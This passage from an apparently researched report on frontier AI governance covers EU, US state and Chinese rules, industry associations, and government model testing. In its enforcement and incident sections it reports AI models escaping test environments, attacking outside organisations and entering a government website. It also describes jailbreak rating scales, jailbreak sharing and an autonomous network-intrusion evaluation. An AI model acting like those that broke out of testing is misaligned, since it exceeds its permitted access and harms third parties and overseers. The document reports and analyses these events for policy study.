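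Meta has the same duties under the AI Act as a signatory with a similar model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies outside the code must demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories can do so by following the code, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so following it does not give them immunity. There is no separate fine for breaking the code, but a company that stopped following it would have to prove in some other way that it was meeting the Act's requirements.

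There is already disagreement over whether outside testing is required by the Act or only by the code. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, finds no such duty in the Act. It traces the requirement to the code and notes that companies had objected that the clause went beyond the law. If the Commission enforces Virkkunen's reading, a measure that signatories accepted voluntarily will in effect also bind Meta, which did not sign the code.

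Under the deletion test from the first section, removing the code would leave the Act's duties in place, but developers and the AI Office would have no agreed tiers, report contents or deadlines. The code therefore has a strong standard-generating function and a procedural one. Its procedures include a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. The code also has a rule-setting function for signatories, because its ban on proceeding with unacceptable risks is more specific than the Act. It has almost no programme function, because it encourages companies to share testing methods and infrastructure but creates no common budget or joint tests.

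The EU's combination of a broad law, a detailed code and a supervising regulator is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended. Markus Anderljung, one of those colleagues, was also a vice-chair for the code's safety chapter.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that models already on the market when the duties began are exempt from enforcement until 2027. For newer models, the AI Office can demand information or access, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

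The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with the formal powers in reserve. The Office used one of those powers within weeks, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of questions, one about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

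Two incidents from the summer are the first serious test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. ECO reports that two models had created more than 700 autonomous agents for the attack. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission requested information from both companies in October and sent further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

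On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

A case could depend on the Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts had questioned whether the Act applies, since both incidents happened during testing. The code is clearer. Its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even during development before release, and to report serious cybersecurity breaches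 within five days. It might therefore be easier to show that a company broke its voluntary promise than that it broke the law, though only the law carries a fine.

### From company policies to state laws

Published safety frameworks went from company policy to law in under three years. After the Seoul commitments, the EU code made having a framework part of a recognised way to comply with a legal duty. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

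The table compares the four regimes. Most of its information comes from CSIS. The start dates of the state laws come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), and the details of the Illinois audits come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| Regime | Main duty | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
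| EU AI Act and code | Assess and reduce systemic risk; signatories give the AI Office a framework | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or of models the Commission designates | Under the code, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life or of serious injury | January 2026 |
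| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent threats | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework; annual independent audit from 2028 | Large frontier developers, with some duties for outside evaluators | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent threats | January 2027 |

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers many more models. Estimates from May 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, used by CSIS, put only three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The EU also counts more kinds of harm. The state laws focus on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, while the EU includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment.

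American penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its own published framework and can be fined for ignoring a safeguard it promised there. But the company still writes the framework and can amend it, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A revision as extensive as Anthropic's in February 2026 would be legal on those terms.

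Commitments to publish a safety framework have carried over into later rules more consistently than commitments to withhold dangerous models. CSIS found four measures in every set of rules it compared: a framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A duty to withhold was not among them. The EU code includes one, based on each signatory's own criteria. In California, a developer has this duty only if its own framework includes it, and only until the developer removes it.

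Legislators dropped other strong measures. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely and placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the later state bills in the comparison revived the shutdown requirement. Legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. New York also removed whistleblower protections.

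Template wording now also passes from law back to companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, based primarily on the EU code and secondarily on existing company policies and SB 53. It serves the standard-generating function because a company could adopt it without being subject to either regime.

### Proposals for compulsory outside evaluation

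Illinois is the first state to require regular independent audits of large frontier developers. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would also require outside evaluation, but CSIS warns that legislators may remove the clause, as California's legislators did with theirs.

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). All three would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by 4 December.

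- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

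These bills rely on the government's own expertise. A government could instead license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to check developers against goals it sets. SB 813, a Californian bill of 2025, proposed a version of this in which certification would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Private bodies could probably hire specialists faster than a government department could. But a developer that chooses and pays its own certifier has a reason to pick a lenient one, so the scheme would depend on the government's willingness to withdraw licences from lenient certifiers.

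Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier AI companies:

- maintain security throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish a safety and security framework
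- adapt to updated standards.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", using technical advice from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government has not yet published a draft law, decided which companies the duties would cover, or set a start date. It announced the plan on the day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. One recommendation was to explore limits on how regulators could use what companies disclose about incidents. Such limits would encourage prompt reporting, but could make it harder to penalise a company for what it reported.

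### Whether pledges lead to law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a trial run for regulation, in which companies learn which measures are workable and legislators avoid imposing rules that fail. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* compares them to early aviation, when airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and regulators later based formal rules on those practices.

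The spread of safety frameworks is good evidence that voluntary commitments can become law. Sixteen months after the Seoul summit, California made a version of the summit's central promise compulsory. CSIS observes that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

This does not prove that the pledges caused the laws. CSIS attributes the similarities to "coevolution", in which the same companies and experts influenced several documents at once. For example, Bengio supported SB 1047 before leading work on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after vetoing the bill. These people might have put similar ideas into law without the pledges, although legislators would have had fewer working examples to copy.

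Pledges may instead let governments postpone regulation. Companies signed the White House commitments in 2023 as a stopgap until regulation arrived, and Congress has still not passed an equivalent law. The clearest case of a voluntary arrangement replacing a binding one that officials had considered came in 2026. That spring, after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House considered requiring safety reviews before models are released. The order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

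Even here, earlier pledges were probably not the main cause. The Trump administration opposed AI regulation because it feared that rules would slow American companies in competition with China, and it also tried to override state laws. It might not have regulated any sooner without the pledges.

Wildeford's argument about speed is more persuasive. Even if pledges lead to law, the process may be too slow. Aviation had decades to turn voluntary practice into law, and regulators could learn from each crash. But AI capabilities can change substantially while a legislature debates one bill, and a severe enough accident might leave no chance to improve the rules afterwards.

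Pledges appear to have influenced the content of the laws more than their timing. Australia, for example, acted after an AI agent had entered a government website, but its plan includes a framework much like those that companies already publish. Legislators who copy industry practice tend to leave out what companies have not already accepted, though they can sometimes go further, as the Illinois audits show.

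### Negligence suits

A voluntary practice can also gain legal force through the courts, without a new statute. Under negligence law, people can recover damages from someone whose failure to take reasonable care injured them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, applies this law to AI developers. Wildeford summarises its three scenarios: a carelessly developed system creates a destructive computer worm, a system pursues its goals in a harmful way, or a developer omits reasonable safeguards against misuse.

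Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do, and a practice can count even if not every company follows it. Suppose a developer releases a model without any filter for biological weapons, and an attacker uses the model to make such a weapon. The victims' lawyers could point to the twelve published frameworks, all of which include safeguards for deployed models, as evidence that the precaution was known and feasible. They would still have to prove that the missing filter made a difference to the attack.

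Industry practice can also help a careless company. If most developers test poorly, a defendant can argue that its tests were normal. American courts do not have to accept this argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboat owners liable because their tugs lacked working radios that could have received storm warnings, although such radios were not yet standard on tugs.

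Voluntary commitments therefore have some legal weight that their signatories may not have intended. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague or withdraw them before a court can use them. If several developers weaken their frameworks at once, it becomes harder to show that any one of them fell below normal practice. Negligence suits normally begin only after someone has suffered harm, so they are a poor substitute for testing when the harm could be catastrophic.

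## Industry associations in the United States and China

Courts and legislators that look to industry practice need a written account of it. In the United States, the Frontier Model Forum is one of the main organisations that write such accounts. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the nonprofit on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House commitments called for companies to join a forum for sharing information about risks. The closest Chinese equivalent, the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), organised a set of safety pledges in December 2024 and has much closer ties to the state.

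### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director still listed the same six members when he testified to a US House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). According to the Forum's *Membership*, a company must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, support outside evaluations and show that it can develop or deploy such models at scale. It must also have a safety review process that could delay or suspend a release, and promise to fund the Forum for at least three years.

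For membership purposes, the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model released in December 2026 could perform worse than the current leaders and still qualify if it outperformed every model in wide use since December 2025. The Forum chose this broad definition to let more companies contribute, but xAI and all Chinese developers are still not members.

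Members' fees fund the Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. Its board has one representative from each company, most of whom work in policy or public affairs. In *Our purpose* (2023), the Forum promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds, but the current description of its governance doesn't mention one. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but it comments on government drafts. Meserole also urged Congress to strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones.

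### Shared terms and a scale for jailbreaks

The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026. The technical reports break a safety framework into parts, such as thresholds, capability tests and safeguards, and explain how to implement each one. One brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those that companies should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private.

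One function of this work is to generate standards, but the companies have adopted the shared vocabulary more fully than any shared measure. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. All six members had already promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, so the Forum may have had little influence on their decision. In May 2025 the Forum also described an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biological risk. Seven months later, METR's comparison showed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind still measured that risk against different baselines.

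A more concrete standard is a scale for rating jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The lack of such a scale mattered in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 went off the market after Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak in it. A week later, it was still unclear whether the flaw was severe or even counted as a jailbreak, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

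After restoring the model, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easy it is to discover.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the first score is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now rate 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

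The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, released later in 2026, combines scores for almost the same four things. One member's draft therefore seems to have become a proposed industry standard within months. The announcement quotes endorsements from representatives of five members, but none from Meta. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, the scale would be of little use for comparing companies. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December.

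Formal standards may follow. Meserole's testimony cites a project at INCITS, an American standards committee for information technology, to write a standard for managing the risks of frontier AI.

### The AI Safety Fund

In late 2023, the Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research grant programme. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. Its second, in November 2025, gave just over $5.2 million to 11 more, selected from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

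The fund's grants have produced tests that people outside the member companies can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Regulators, academics and developers' safety teams can obtain the questions. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but in late 2025 it was withholding them pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

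This is a clear programme function, though the fund has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, an association of six developers, then took over and now manages money for research on the dangers of models like its members' own. Researchers who hope for another grant have some reason not to embarrass those developers. The second round did support critical work, including a project to detect AI agents that scheme against their operators, but most of the money is now spent.

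### The information-sharing agreement

All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* and its later brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe the main steps:

1. A member learns something that fits one of three categories. It may be a weakness in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak, or a threat, such as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model. The third category is a capability that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.
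2. The member decides whether to share it. The Forum calls the sharing voluntary, and its public descriptions mention no deadline and no duty to pass on a particular finding.
3. The information goes to other members through a confidential system. The Forum designed the system to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.
4. The recipients may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. They include testing models, improving safeguards, detecting misuse and planning for incidents.

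Suppose Microsoft shared a prompt that defeats the safeguards against biological weapons. OpenAI could test its own models with the prompt and train a filter to block it, but could not use the information to make a product more capable.

The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, says members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. By May, the Forum was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

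These are the participants' own accounts, and they don't give the number of flaws that companies shared or fixed. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* said the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear, and the later updates only partly clarify them. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, adds that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how anyone would enforce it. The jailbreak that Amazon reportedly found in Fable is the kind of discovery the agreement covers, but it is unclear whether Amazon used the Forum's system to report it.

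The Forum plans to extend the arrangement to other frontier developers and possibly to governments. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The Forum also argues that taking part should not trigger a legal duty to report incidents, because companies would then share less. They probably would, but the absence of such a duty would also let companies discuss near misses among themselves without telling a regulator.

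The agreement mainly has a procedural function. Without it, members could still publish their findings or contact one another, but they would lose a regular and legally protected way to do so. The test datasets are joint work, so they add a programme function.

### Whether the Forum can discipline a member

The Forum has rules for joining and limits on how members can use shared information. But its published criteria include no procedure for suspending, fining or expelling a member, and the board that oversees it consists of the companies' representatives. If an unpublished charter contains such a procedure, outsiders cannot know when it applies.

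The conditions are also loose enough that a company can weaken its policy considerably and still meet them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but this did not put its membership at risk because it still had a review process that could delay a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard from an advocacy group, placed Meta in a lower tier of companies with major gaps in their safety frameworks and risk disclosure. Meta was still a member six months later. The Forum's rule-setting function is therefore weak and works mainly when companies are admitted.

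### China's safety commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies signed AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, including Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, also lists Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The companies promised to assess models before making them public, continue testing them afterwards and fix security vulnerabilities promptly. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation strongly resemble the Seoul commitments.

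AIIA's partners released a revised version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) reproduces the text, whose seven commitments cover safety teams, model testing, data, infrastructure, transparency, research on frontier risks and international cooperation. The revision added the material on international cooperation and preventing misuse "in frontier fields".

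The revised text uses language similar to that of the Seoul commitments but lacks their central promise. Signatories agree to set "realistic" baselines for risk, but they do not commit to publishing thresholds or to withholding a model whose risks they cannot control. The text also doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. In these respects it is closer to the White House commitments.

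Also in July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework that is more demanding than the AIIA commitments. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt development or release, covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The two organizations offer the framework as an example, and companies that sign the AIIA commitments do not have to use it.

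Chinese law makes it harder to judge how much the pledges add. Since 2023, public chatbots and similar services that can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment before release. A signatory may test such a service only because the law requires it. The legal assessment deals mostly with content, discrimination and individual rights, so the pledges could make more difference to tests for catastrophic misuse. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities, but has not published the results.

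### One institute with several roles

AIIA is less independent of the state than the Forum is. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, provides its secretariat, and CAICT's president is AIIA's secretary-general. SESEC (2026), a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that a former vice minister of industry and information technology chairs AIIA's strategic committee. A serving official from the ministry attended AIIA's plenary meeting in February 2026.

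CAICT led the drafting of the revised pledges, and it also tests models. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024, and AIIA helps recruit companies to take part. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, judged the benchmark the most regularly updated of three Chinese safety evaluations. The 2026 programme extends to smartphones, AI agents and coding tools. In a separate 2025 exercise, CAICT tested 15 code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high-risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code.

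CAICT therefore both gathers pledges and tests models, though its tests do not establish whether signatories keep their pledges. A benchmark score, for example, cannot show whether a company has a safety team or protects its data. When CAICT released the revised commitments, it said that it would promote them through disclosure and testing. That month, DeepSeek and some other signatories reportedly described how they had carried out the first version, but these accounts are self-reported.

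CAICT's role in standards is more limited. Its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), offers companies a practical framework, which is a standard in the broad sense that others can adopt it. But the main national standards for AI security come from a different body, National Technical Committee 260. One of its standards, from April 2025, lists 31 categories of risk and sets criteria for testing generative AI services before release.

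The revised pledges also carry the name of another organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, treat it as China's counterpart to government AI safety institutes elsewhere. Its clearest function so far is as a meeting place for Chinese and foreign specialists. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion of evaluation and standards, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, warn that it faces obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence.

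### The two associations compared

| | Frontier Model Forum | AIIA and CAICT |
|---|---|---|
| Companies taking part | Six members, all American | 17 original signatories; five more companies signed the revision |
| Closeness to the state | Company representatives form the board; members pay the costs | A government-affiliated institute runs the secretariat; a former vice minister chairs a committee |
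| Published output | Briefs, technical reports, a jailbreak scale, tests built with its grants | Two versions of the pledges, a safety benchmark, guidance for industry |
| Evidence of changed conduct | Members' reports that shared information improved their safeguards | Reported self-disclosures by some signatories |

The Chinese arrangement reaches more companies and has an institute that can test their products. Published evidence of cooperation between competitors is stronger for the Forum, whose members fund joint research and share information about flaws. CAICT's official ties might also give it more influence over a company that ignored its promises, but there is no public case of it penalising one.

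Neither association can cite a release that a company delayed because of its membership or pledge. The Future of Life Institute put Meta, a member of the American association, in the same tier as DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (which signed in Seoul as Zhipu). Membership therefore doesn't guarantee better practice than signing the Chinese pledges.

### Whether such bodies mainly answer public concern

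A person who had worked with the Forum argued that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body, which may not solve the problem. The remark appears in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. It concerned a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a stronger industry organisation, but it applies to the Forum too. A company can cite its membership as evidence of responsibility, while outsiders see little of what membership requires.

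The Forum's board consists only of company representatives, and its agreement is secret. Both facts support this criticism, as does the conflict of interest between developers and the public, which led Schuett and colleagues to call for outside oversight. In China, companies may also sign pledges to please officials.

The best evidence against the criticism is work that remains useful whatever the companies' motives. A regulator can run the Virology Capabilities Test on a member's model without relying on the Forum's word, and researchers can check the jailbreak scale by rating the same jailbreaks independently. CAICT's finding that two of 15 coding models were high-risk is similar evidence from China, since CAICT would have had little reason to report it if the exercise were meant only to reassure the public.

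The information-sharing agreement might be an even stronger answer, because fixing a jailbreak across six companies would reduce risk directly. The Forum could support that claim without revealing anything dangerous by publishing how many flaws its members shared each year and how long the recipients took to fix them.

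## Government AI institutes and their international network

Frontier Model Forum members report on their own cooperation, and outsiders mostly cannot check those reports. A government institute can test a model itself and publish the results, but it usually needs the developer to supply the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute.

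### How the two institutes obtain models

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. AISI collaborates with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also date from May 2026. NIST announced at the same time that CAISI's earlier partnerships had new terms to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

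The American agreements cover research and testing before and after release. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers had often reduced or removed a model's safeguards for these tests. This lets evaluators measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. AISI can also switch off the filters that developers normally place around their models.

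CAISI's stated aims, quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, are to share information, drive "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, and AISI has since reported on the cyber capabilities of several newer models. But CAISI's total number of evaluations includes some of models that were still unreleased, so it is a poor measure of how much outsiders can learn from the testing.

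Neither institute can stop a developer from releasing a model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the British institute the tasks of informing policy and providing technical tools for regulation. A developer could receive an alarming result and still release the model. The institutes' influence depends on whether developers, ministers or the public act on what they report.

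The institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer, because anyone can download them. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

### The White House's 30-day review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit their most capable models for government review for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump dropped plans to sign that version in May, citing competition with China, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

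The order creates no licensing requirement and, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, explicitly rules out a mandatory approval process. If reviewers find a serious danger on day 29, they can warn the developer but cannot require it to delay release.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a classified benchmark will determine which models qualify for the scheme. The public therefore cannot check whether the scheme was meant to cover a model that skipped the review.

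Accounts also differ on when the 30 days end. Tom's Hardware places the period before any wider release, while the law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* places it before release to trusted partners. The law firm's version would cover models that never go on general sale, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation.

TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) raises further questions about release timelines and business purchasing. Large customers might come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, in which case developers would lose business by staying out of a formally optional scheme.

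Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, but not to design new ones. In the evaluation AISI published in December 2026, a typical successful run took less than two days, but AISI had spent five months building the test.

### A test on a hardened company network

The December evaluation used a simulated network called Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no planted route to the goal.

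Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for controlling accounts and permissions. The network's defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that looks for attacks on individual machines, and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

Each run began on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. AISI told the model to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research section and gave it no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can use this type of hash to log in without knowing the password.

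| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

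The perfect scores do not prove that the models would always succeed, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still win twelve times in a row about once in every twenty attempts at the whole series. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to other networks, for several reasons:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the runs do not show what a customer could make the public versions do.
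- No human or AI security team watched the network or responded to the attack.
- Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

A misconfigured router also made the task easier than AISI intended. It let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected systems without first breaking in. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can break into one.

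AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human helper might improve the results, so the test could also have made the models look weaker than they are. The institute had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

### How others used the result

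The NCSC used the result in its advice to British organisations. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called it a significant step up in capability and urged organisations to reassess their resilience. The agency recommended treating cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date and taking old systems offline. Haigh also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

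The result also bears on OpenAI's own safety rating. OpenAI gives two ways for a model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity:

- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

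In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (CursDeGuvernare, 2026) reports that AISI later concluded that its findings supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. The evidence fits the second definition fairly well, because the models worked out their own attack on a hardened network. It supports the first definition much less, because that definition involves many real systems and the test used one simulated network.

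Both models already had public versions when the report came out, so the published result could not have influenced the decision to release them. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards beforehand. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did not refuse the remaining 8.5%, but OpenAI also monitors how people use it. AISI ran its test without any of these protections, so the test cannot show how well they work.

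The evaluation therefore confirmed the rating OpenAI had already given the models. It would have mattered more if OpenAI had rated them lower, because outsiders would then have had strong independent evidence against the company's judgement.

### The attack on a real software project

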